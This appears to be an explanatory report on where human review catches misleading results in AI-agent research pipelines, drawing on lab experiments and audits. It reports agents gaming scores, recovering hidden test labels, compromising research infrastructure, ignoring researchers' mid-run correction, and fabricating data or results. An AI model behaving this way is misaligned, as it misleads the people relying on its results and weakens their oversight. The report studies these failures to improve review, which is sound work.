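# Where human review has the most leverage in an automated research pipeline

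## The automated research pipeline and its three review points

An automated research pipeline is a sequence of steps in which AI agents take a piece of research from a question to a finished result with little human help. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it search the literature, write and execute code, and choose its next step based on the results. One pass through the sequence, from instructions to finished output, is called a run. People still write the instructions and have to decide whether to believe the output.

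Agents now do a large share of this work. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests (code changes proposed for review) on the code-hosting site GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

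Human reading speed has not kept up with the pipeline's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that code review becomes a bottleneck once firms start using agents. So a person with, say, ten hours a week for review has to choose where in the pipeline to spend them.

### One experiment, from question to write-up

One of the simplest experiments tests whether method A beats method B on a given dataset. For example, A and B could be two ways of training a program to sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, and the dataset could be a few thousand labelled scans. The work passes through six stages: question, plan, code, run, analysis and write-up. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a page in a Harvard engineering handbook, lists nearly the same six stages, starting with a literature review.

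The first step is to decide that A against B is a question worth asking. A person often makes this decision. For example, *pAI/MSc* (2026), a pipeline for machine learning theory, starts from a hypothesis that a human supplies. Other systems leave the decision to the agent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which takes a research area from its user, builds an archive of ideas and discards any that are too similar to existing papers.

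At the plan stage, the agent turns the question into a test that A could fail. It chooses the scans to hold back for testing, the metric, the number of repeats, the margin that counts as a win, and how well tuned B should be. B is the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, a separate agent did this, writing out the claims, datasets, baselines and metrics. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage pipeline of the same name, in which three agents debate instead. One proposes risky hypotheses, one asks whether the hardware and time allow them, and one looks for weaknesses. A synthesizer then reduces the debate to two to four testable hypotheses.

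Next, the agent writes the program that trains and scores both methods. Before running this code, AutoResearchClaw checks it for defects such as a score typed into the program instead of computed.

The run stage comes next, where most of the activity happens and a person is least likely to be watching. When code crashes or A comes out behind, the agent changes something and tries again. The AI Scientist organises this as a branching search. It gets a first version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then does ablations (repeats with one component removed, to see what that component contributes), carrying the best-performing version forward at each step. After a weak or failed result, AutoResearchClaw chooses between adjusting the experiment and dropping the hypothesis for a new one.

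Analysis turns raw scores into a finding. If A scored 91% and B scored 89%, for example, the finding depends on whether that gap holds up across repeated runs. AutoResearchClaw uses a second panel of agents at this stage. One agent challenges statistical significance, and another looks for data leakage, meaning test answers that ended up in the training data.

The AI Scientist writes its paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It then searches for citations in 20 rounds and passes the paper to an automated reviewer. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a longer loop in which one agent criticises the draft and another runs extra experiments to answer the criticism. The loop repeats until the manuscript passes.

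Because of these loops, the pipeline is only roughly linear. Results can send the agent back to a new hypothesis, so the final paper may be based on a different plan from the one a person approved.

### The same path for a coding task

A coding task compresses these stages. A person writes an issue, which is a short description of a bug or a wanted feature, and assigns it to an agent. The issue serves as the question and much of the plan. GitHub described the remaining steps when it introduced its coding agent. The agent sets up a development environment and pushes changes to a draft pull request as it works, and a person can follow each step in a session log. At the end, the agent requests a review, and the reviewer can merge the change, reject it or send it back with comments.

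GitHub put two human checks on this path. At launch, a person had to approve the agent's pull request before the automated build and test workflows would run. In projects that require approvals, GitHub also bars the person who assigned the task from approving the result, so a second person has to review it (*Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*).

The change usually comes with only a description, not a paper. The claim to check is that the change does what the issue asked and breaks nothing else. Checking this can take a while because most pull requests touch more than one file. By Rojas's account of the GitHub figures, about 87% of agent-started pull requests do, compared with 79% of the others.

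### What a reviewer can see and still change

Before a run, people set its specification: the question, data, metric, baselines, limits and success criteria. Specification-time review checks the specification, or the agent's plan, before the run starts. Mid-run review checks or redirects the work while it is under way. Output-time review checks the finished paper, result or code change before anyone uses it. Any of these reviews is a gate if the pipeline stops until someone approves.

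| Review point | Visible in the A-versus-B experiment | Visible in the coding task | Still open to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-time | The question, data, metric, baseline and rule for a win; no results | The issue and any plan the agent has written; no code | Everything, for the price of rewriting some text |
| Mid-run | Code so far, early scores, failed attempts | Changes in the draft pull request, session log | The remaining steps; a change of direction throws away finished work |
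| Output-time | The paper, its numbers and the final code; failed attempts only if the logs survive and the reviewer opens them | The complete change and its test results | The wording of claims, cheaply; the experiment or design, only through more work by the agent |

Suppose the plan allows fifty rounds of tuning for A and none for B. A specification-time reviewer who notices this can fix it with one sentence, for every run that uses the specification. The same reviewer can't catch a later coding error that causes the agent to test A on scans it was trained on, because the error hasn't happened yet. An output-time reviewer does have evidence of that error, because the score is suspiciously good. But the paper may present one clean comparison and leave out forty discarded ones, and then a reviewer would need the logs (the record of commands, intermediate results and failed attempts) to detect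 the selection.

Early review can stop an error before it spreads, but the reviewer has no evidence to work from yet. A late reviewer has the result but may not have the history that produced it. Reviewing mid-run provides some evidence while there is still time to limit an error's spread, but a run can last for hours or days, and somebody has to know when to look.

Late review also creates an incentive to approve. Gothelf argues in *The Last Cheap Moment* that a reviewer at the end receives the output without the reasons behind it and must either approve it or start over. Because the money is already spent, the reviewer approves. Gothelf writes about product teams in a consultant's style and is reasoning from personal experience with agents, so this mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

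### Misleading results, catch rate and leverage

A misleading result is an output that would lead a careful reader to a false belief. The cause can be fabrication (the agent makes up B's score), a flawed test (the training and test scans overlap) or an overstated claim (A wins on one dataset but is described in the abstract as better for medical images in general). If the paper states plainly that nobody tuned B, a careful reader will discount A's win, so the result is weak but not misleading.

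Much bad output is not misleading. Yamada and colleagues list common failures of The AI Scientist, some of which mislead readers and some of which don't. Naive or underdeveloped ideas make a paper dull and duplicate figures clutter it, but neither leaves the reader with a false belief. An incorrect implementation of the main idea does, because the paper then reports on a method that nobody ran. Inaccurate citations also mislead, because the cited sources don't support the claims. A run that crashes and reports the crash has failed without misleading anyone, as has one that honestly reports that A does not beat B. Such negative findings can be useful. The one AI Scientist manuscript to score above the acceptance threshold at a machine learning workshop reported a negative result.

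The distinction also applies to code, where a change that fails its tests has failed visibly, while one that passes because the agent weakened the tests is misleading.

Two quantities describe how well review deals with such results. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. Leverage is the number of misleading results prevented per hour of reviewer time, which can be written as

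leverage = (e × c × f × k) / h

where e is the number of errors present at the review point, c the catch rate, f the share of caught errors that someone then fixes or withdraws, k the number of misleading results each error would have gone on to cause, and h the hours spent.

A higher catch rate can come with lower leverage. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has 20 finished papers, 8 of which are misleading because of one error each. The reviewer finds 4 of the 8 in 10 hours, and the team withdraws them. The catch rate is 50% and the leverage is 0.4 per hour. A more thorough reviewer finds 7 in 40 hours, which raises the catch rate to 88% but lowers the leverage to 0.175 per hour.

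Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on a flawed specification and has only a one-in-four chance of spotting the flaw. If eight runs share the specification and the flaw would spoil them all, the expected leverage is 2 per hour. If only one run uses it, the expected leverage is 0.25 per hour, lower than for the reviewer of finished papers. An hour spent on a sound specification prevents nothing. The case for early review therefore depends heavily on k and on how often specifications are flawed.

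### Four positions on where to look

Gothelf advises finding the step after which it becomes hard to reverse course and putting the human one step before it, which amounts to checking the specification or plan. Some research pipelines already produce a document suited to this check. In *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system commits to a "pre-registered main-result contract" before it tests anything, so the paper can be compared with a fixed promise. After letting agents do alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), Anthropic reached the related conclusion that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Checking the plan is not enough, however, because an agent can depart from a good one. The Kempner Institute warns that agents can write code that scores well without doing what the text describes, and reading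 the plan will not reveal that.

Others would spend the hours on the output, since that is what people will believe or use. The Kempner Institute advises reading the code behind a reported result and treating the results of fully autonomous runs as leads to verify. For software, *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls review the most leveraged skill at present because agents write code faster than anyone can become confident in it. Osmani would scale the effort to what breaks if the change is wrong, how long the code will live and how many people must understand it. But Osmani uses "leveraged" to mean that review is the bottleneck, and a step can be a bottleneck because each hour spent on it achieves little. An hour of reading finished code therefore doesn't necessarily prevent more misleading results than an hour spent earlier.

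A third view favors a few review points spread over the whole run. Liu and colleagues argue that human expertise is most valuable at a small number of decision points. In one experiment, they ran AutoResearchClaw in seven modes with different amounts of human involvement, from full autonomy to approval at every stage. One mode stops for review three times, at literature screening, experiment design and final quality review. Others keep only the early stops or only the late ones. They report that targeted intervention consistently beat both full autonomy and approval at every stage. According to *pAI/MSc*, the developers of an earlier system, Agent Laboratory, also showed that human feedback at stage boundaries improved outcomes. However, the measure Liu and colleagues used is poorly suited to this report, because they scored whole papers for overall quality. A person who steers an agent toward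 a more interesting hypothesis raises that score without preventing any false beliefs.

AutoResearchClaw can also choose when to pause for human review, based on its estimated uncertainty. This saves reviewers time if the estimate is high when the agent is likely to be wrong. If the agent is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the system continues without review.

The most radical proposal is to replace most human reading of the output with automated checks. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, started from the constraint "I will not read a line of this code". Martin instead uses rules that block known failure patterns, reviews by several different models (one sees only the change, one the whole codebase, one only the specification) and an automatic loop of fixing and re-checking. Humans still write the requirements and try out the finished software as a user would. Martin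 concedes that the models can all reach the same wrong conclusion if the specification is wrong, that teams lose the shared knowledge they gained by reading each other's code, and that passing every check does not prove that nothing needs fixing.

This may not carry over well from software to research. Martin's example is a service that delivers live football scores, which anyone can check against the game. The X-ray experiment has no such outside reference, because the experiment is itself the evidence on whether A beats B. Automated checks can still help guard against fabrication. AutoResearchClaw keeps a registry of every value its experiments produced and rejects a draft if the results section contains a number that isn't in the registry. This can confirm that 91% came from a run, but someone still has to read the plan or the code to judge whether B had a fair chance in that run.

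## How laboratories divide the work between agents and people

Several laboratories have described how their staff work with research agents and where people now step into the pipeline. Anthropic's description is the most detailed. In April 2026 the company published an experiment in which nine agents spent five days on an open research problem, and reported what the people involved did and how the agents cheated. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter summary.

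### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a problem people may face later, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small and openly available. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. On the main dataset, the student had to pick the better of two chat responses. It could learn from the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong, but not from the dataset's correct labels.

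The score is called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and S is its accuracy when it trains without correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and a student with correct labels scored 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

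Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited entries to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues concede that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. The best of many entries on such a set looks better than it really is. Such luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97, but it is a reason to give more weight to the later tests on new data.

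### What the people did

Most of the human work came before the agents started. The researchers chose this problem because a program can grade it. They picked two models with a wide performance gap, both small enough that each training run took under two hours. They built three datasets: one of chat preferences, one for checking math answers and one for checking code. Each had a second test set that was harder or came from a different source. They kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces and put the scoring program on a separate server. They also supplied working code for the older methods, a forum where agents could post findings, and shared storage.

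Each agent received one short, deliberately vague direction. One direction was to use interpretability tools, methods for reading a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets.

During the run, people could follow the experiments on a dashboard and launch new ones, but the agents chose their own hypotheses, experiments and analyses without waiting for approval. Afterwards, people inspected the methods, disqualified entries that had gamed the score, and tried some of the remaining methods elsewhere. Wen and colleagues' impression was that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have.

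### How the agents gamed the score

The team had worked hard to make the datasets resistant to gaming, but agents still gamed two of the three. In the math data, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer. In the coding data, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of those groups tended to be correct. Agents exploited the scoring too. They trained one method from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best, and they recovered some hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

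None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, though their specification-time review did catch some problems. For example, they balanced right and wrong coding answers at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone. The list of hacks doesn't include shortcuts removed in advance, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the flaws the early review caught. But people who knew the task well and were looking for exactly this kind of flaw still missed several.

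People found the hacks by examining what the agents had done, which required review during the run or once the output was ready. The team patched the environment, but the agents found new ways around the patches. In the end the team let the agents optimize only on the chat data and kept math and coding for later tests.

Limiting the number of submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was very tight, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A cap gives agents fewer scores, but each score still reveals some information about the hidden labels. The agents used their label-recovery attempts on the five test examples they were least sure of.

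A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), closed this leak by changing the specification. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program tested that model on examples the agent never saw, so the agent couldn't flip one prediction at a time. A Claude-based monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those were repeat runs of the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The two studies differ in task, model and monitoring, so they don't make a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, people used what they learned from examining one set of runs to write the specification for the next, which protected every run from this leak.

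### Directions helped and fixed workflows hurt

Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that had distinct starting directions with nine that had none. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents quickly converged on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The researchers found this convergence in the logs by having Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families and tracking how widely the agents were spread across them over time. They could not have seen it from the winning methods alone.

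One team found that its agents got worse results when they had to follow a fixed order of steps: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, and analyze. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following this order went on to full training anyway, while agents with no set workflow first ran a small experiment to test the assumption. Choosing specific ideas in advance also made results worse, because many that sounded principled didn't work and the agents had already committed to them. These findings come from comparisons between development runs, and the team says it did not validate them at full scale.

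In Anthropic's experiment, people fixed the data, the metric and the baselines and left the method open. A reviewer who settles these at the specification stage but also insists on approving the method step by step may slow the work without making the result more trustworthy. The AutoResearchClaw experiment is consistent with this, since requiring approval at every stage did worse than stopping at a few targeted points.

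The value of human directions is less certain than the April result suggests. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a paper on one of the behaviors under study. They started 30 runs from these ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The results may differ from April's because the April directions were vague hints, while the August ones were specific proposals. In April, specific proposals written by Claude had done badly. The August agents also used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less human direction.

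### What survived outside the original dataset

The researchers next tested two of the agents' methods on the math and coding data, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, twice the best human-tuned result on code. The other scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

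Wen and colleagues then ran a test on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, using the company's own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their method of eliciting the model's preferences, which forced a one-word choice between A and B, was too crude. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

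Both tests checked the pipeline's output, and no earlier check could have replaced them. A person reading the specification or watching the dashboard would have seen a score climbing toward 1 on data with hidden labels, but could not have told how much of the gain depended on that dataset. Someone had to hold back two datasets for the tests, but nobody had to read 800 hours of logs.

The published summary also contains an error. It says the production test used the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report describes a production test only of a weaker method, which scored 0.78 on the chat data. The news site The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated the summary's version, that the winning method had failed in production. A careful reader of either would conclude that Anthropic had tried the 0.97 method at scale and seen it fail. That is a misleading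 result by the definition used here, and anyone who checked the summary against the report would have caught it in minutes.

### Is the design of evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues claim that evaluation design is becoming the bottleneck. They define it as choosing data and metrics that agents can optimize without producing misleading results. Their experiment supports the claim better than their argument does. Skilled people carefully built three evaluations, and only one was fit for agents to optimize against.

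In the August study, when agents optimized on a single benchmark (a standard test with a fixed way of scoring), the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so people had to assemble three to five benchmarks for each behavior. They accepted a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. This work was part of what made the study's gains believable, whereas the time people spent on research ideas brought no measurable gain. The formal version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), includes the main limitation in its title. The failures must be "well-characterized" because agents have nothing to improve against where nobody has written a benchmark.

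All of this evidence comes from overlapping teams working through Anthropic. An outside group, the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact, reports similar trouble in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Its runs use four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours and produce a couple of hundred submissions each. In one run, the agents had to write a blog post defending an assigned claim, and a language model scored the drafts. The agents soon learned that the scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text until it happened to score well. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers noticed mid-run and told the agents to do proper research, but the agents gave priority to their original, flawed instruction to maximize the score.

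Another of Arcadia's runs complicates the claim. The agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular cue) that would survive further training. They hit the maximum score almost at once, which would normally count as a failure of design. They then built harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia calls this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. Arcadia thinks that the agents, with no score to chase, were free to pursue what the researchers wanted. That fits the view that human-written metrics often measure the wrong thing. It also suggests that agents can do some of the evaluation design, at least when they have nothing to gain from an easy test.

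For problems that a computer can't score, the bottleneck may instead be testing ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, agrees that ideas have become easy to generate but argues that validating them is slow and holds research back. It describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, in which Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two candidates and an AI agent picked three. In laboratory tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's candidates showed a benefit, while two of the agent's did. In a case like this, scientists already know what a good test looks like, and the effort is in running it.

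The claim therefore holds up best for work where agents optimize an automatic score, which covers much of machine learning. Even there, it is a judgment about where effort is going, because neither Anthropic study measured how researchers' hours shifted. A reviewer of such runs has good reason to check the metric and the data early. Anthropic's experience also shows that the reviewer will not find every flaw this way, so the specification should reserve a dataset for a final test.

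### Workflows at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and MiniMax

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents doing defined tasks within priorities set by people, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. People also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. For example, on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service its training runs depended on and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

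People have a smaller role at the end of the work in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes an OpenAI team that built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Engineers choose the tasks, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check that the product works. Agents write the code, review each other's changes and often merge them. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so making everything wait is worse than fixing mistakes later, but admits that this approach would be irresponsible where output is low.

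That reasoning depends on someone noticing the mistake. If a button breaks in an app with daily users, someone will probably complain and an agent can fix it the same day, but readers may never complain about a flawed comparison in a research paper.

The team moved much of its human effort into writing rules. Engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. They now write their standards into the project as automatic checks, and agents regularly scan for violations. A correction made this way applies to every later change, which raises k in the formula for leverage. But Lopopolo also reports that as output grew, people's capacity for quality assurance became the bottleneck, so the limit was on checking products rather than designing tests.

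Google DeepMind has agents for several kinds of research, including AlphaEvolve, which helped the mathematician Terence Tao with open Erdős problems. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) is the company's fullest account of a human role. It describes a tool for outside mathematicians, so it shows how the company thinks the work should be divided more than how its own staff divide it. A coordinating agent first discusses the problem with the user and drafts a research question and goals. Work starts when the user approves them. The user can redirect the agents at any time, and the coordinator asks for help when the agents are stuck. Several AI reviewers must all approve a report before the system marks it as finished. If they can't agree, the user gets the report with a warning.

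The experiences of two early users show why approving the question at the start isn't enough. Gergely Bérczi brought in a set of conjectures, and an agent's calculations showed that one was false as stated for the two smallest cases. The agent changed the statement and then tried to prove the new version. Marc Lackenby read a proof that an AI reviewer had rejected, saw how to fill the gap, and resolved an open question in group theory. He could do this because the system keeps its failed attempts and shows them to the user.

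Zheng and colleagues also report that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes leaves the flaw in place but hides it from the AI reviewers who sign off on the work. They say this is relatively rare and that people also find such arguments hard to untangle. If a person reads only approved reports, the errors left in them will therefore tend to be well hidden.

In March 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax described how its reinforcement learning team works day to day. A researcher discusses an experimental idea with an agent, which then searches the literature, launches and monitors the experiment, reads the logs and fixes the code. People join for critical decisions and discussions. In a separate exercise, the company's M2.7 model spent more than 100 rounds improving the software that surrounds a coding model, and itself decided whether to keep or undo each change.

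| Workflow | Who sets the question | Who may interrupt | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment (Wen and colleagues) | Researchers set the problem, data, metric and starting directions; agents choose the methods | Researchers, who follow a dashboard | Researchers, who inspect methods, disqualify hacked entries and retest on new data |
| OpenAI research (OpenAI) | People set priorities and assign tasks | People, who steer agents during tasks and can halt training | People judge results and decide on scaling and deployment |
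| OpenAI software team (Lopopolo) | Engineers choose tasks and write acceptance criteria | Engineers, by commenting on a pull request; the agent can also ask for a decision | Agents review and often merge; engineers check that the product works |
| Google DeepMind's mathematics tool (Zheng and colleagues) | The user approves a question and goals that an agent has drafted | The user, at any time; agents ask for help when stuck | All AI reviewers; the user gets unresolved reports with a warning |
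| MiniMax's reinforcement learning team (MiniMax) | A researcher, in discussion with an agent | Researchers, for critical decisions | Researchers, for critical decisions; in the 100-round exercise, the model itself |

People set or approve the question in all five workflows. The workflows differ mostly in final sign-off, which ranges from researchers retesting a method on new data to agents merging their own code. The middle column shows where people are allowed to interrupt a run, which doesn't mean they do. Lopopolo writes that single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist whom Google DeepMind interviewed, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight. A scientist on that schedule reviews a run in progress only if it is still going in the morning.

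### What the laboratories measured

Much of the table relies on the laboratories' own accounts. Statements about who sets priorities or makes critical decisions describe how an organization intends to work, and outsiders can't easily check them. A few figures are measurements. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The company also sorted its agents' output by type and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. That is consistent with people setting the priorities, but it is weak evidence, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for a project takes thousands of lines.

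In an analysis of sessions with its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the broader claim that in engineering people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The measured figures only partly support that claim, since people still made about a fifth of the execution decisions.

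Other figures are less well supported. MiniMax says its model handles 30% to 50% of the reinforcement learning workflow but doesn't explain how it got that range. It also reports a 30% improvement from the 100-round exercise, measured on internal evaluations. MiniMax writes that its agent software builds some of its evaluation sets itself, and given what happened to two of Anthropic's three datasets, the improvement should be tested separately before anyone relies on it. Lopopolo can count about 1,500 merged pull requests, but the team estimated, rather than measured, that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The count also doesn't measure how many merged changes were wrong.

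OpenAI's count of interventions comes closest to measuring human review. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automatic classifier produced the figure, which covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. It is good evidence that people still steer agents through longer work, but it doesn't show how much leverage their interventions had, because it would count stopping a false result the same as supplying a missing file path.

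## Where misleading results enter the pipeline

An error census records what was wrong and where the problem began, which OpenAI's count of interventions leaves out. To make one, a team takes a random sample of finished runs, including those that reviewers approved, and lists every claim that would mislead a careful reader. For each claim, the team traces the error back through the draft, logs, code and plan to its origin, the step that first went wrong. The team also records the error's first visibility, the earliest point when someone with access to the work so far could have seen the problem.

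A review can catch an error only once the error is visible, which may be later than when it enters the pipeline. The unequal tuning in the X-ray example begins in the plan and is visible there. The flaw in the math data of Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment also began in the specification, but nobody recognized it until an agent used the shortcut during the run. An invented citation doesn't exist until the agent writes the paper, so no earlier review can find it.

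What a reviewer can see also depends on what the system keeps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A census of errors should count them by origin, because one mistake can appear in many outputs. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five research systems, one of them their own. Three papers from AutoResearchClaw contained the same reference with a made-up title, which came from a hand-edited file of well-known papers that ships with the system. Counted by origin, this is one error rather than three, and correcting the file also keeps it out of later papers.

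### Benchmarks and metrics chosen at the start

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports four controlled tests of two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. The agents had to build a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data.

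The researchers first tested how the agents choose benchmarks. They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled their order for every run and asked the agent to pick four. Beside each name was a "best previous score", which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it picked the first four datasets on the list. When the researchers removed the previous scores, the figure was 79.6%. The AI Scientist did respond to the scores. When they were shown, 47.1% of its choices fell in the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when they were not.

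A paper that tests A only on easy datasets makes A look better than it is. Taking the first four datasets from a shuffled list doesn't favor A in the same way, but a reader will probably assume the agent had a reason for choosing them.

To test whether an agent cherry-picks metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally sensible versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to correct answers on sequences with more distinct shapes, and the other gives more weight to those with more distinct colors. The researchers could make either score lower than the other by mislabeling selected test examples. An agent that cherry-picks would then report only the higher score.

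In tests by Luo and colleagues, Agent Laboratory chose which scores to report mostly by their order in the instructions. When the shape score was listed first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape score was the less flattering of the two. When the color score was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist often reported both scores, but in many runs it used neither and substituted another measure, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system.

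The systems made both choices early and then kept them. Agent Laboratory chose its metric during planning and its datasets right after preparing the data, and in pilot runs the datasets never changed afterwards. The AI Scientist's papers generally followed the experiments in its first idea file. A person who checked before the experiments began could therefore have seen these choices and changed them with little effort, provided the plan also listed the datasets that the agent had passed over.

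These rates come from two 2025 systems and are weak evidence of how often current agents choose badly. In several of the 2026 studies below, people choose the data and the metric, so the agent can't pick an easy benchmark.

### Experiments that shrink during the run

Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage and found a different problem. They secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A method that has learned the true rule perfectly will disagree with the flipped labels, so its score can't go much above 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the agent had looked at the test answers.

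The researchers found no peeking in 20 runs of each system, but The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth after scoring itself on either a smaller sample of the data it was given or a dataset it had made up. Agent Laboratory did this twice, once with a subset and once with synthetic data, which it justified in its logs as a way to work faster. Neither of those two papers mentioned the change, and some of The AI Scientist's papers also omitted it.

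In one run, Agent Laboratory replaced the dataset with synthetic data and scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%. The score doesn't look suspicious and the plan listed the right data, so a reviewer would have to open the code or the logs to discover the replacement.

Agents also invent data when something breaks. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes agents that respond to a failed analysis by filling the gap with synthetic placeholder data, then report results as if the analysis had worked. The benchmark pressures agents to finish tasks that they can't finish honestly, and 34.2% of 231 runs ended in fabrication or misrepresentation. Because the benchmark creates these dilemmas deliberately, the rate for ordinary work is likely to be lower. Mid-run reviewers can still look for this pattern by checking what the agent did just after an error message.

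Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents scaled down whole research designs. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

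The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the agents had used hand-picked or synthetic data without good reason, drawn unsupported conclusions, added little to earlier work and written unclearly. The logs show how this happened. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no detector of this type could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

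Most of these faults make a paper weak without making it misleading. The agents' own AI reviewers had already pointed out the hand-picked data, and the agents added caveats, which didn't fix the research but made readers who saw them harder to mislead. The argument that no detector could work is misleading, because a few failed attempts can't establish it. The task specification may have contributed. It required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing, and Kirgis and colleagues think this may have pushed the agent toward a negative result. Someone reading the instructions beforehand could have added that option in a sentence.

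The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In a rerun of the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol did find and use a real-world dataset, but its experiments were again too small.

### Results selected after the scores are in

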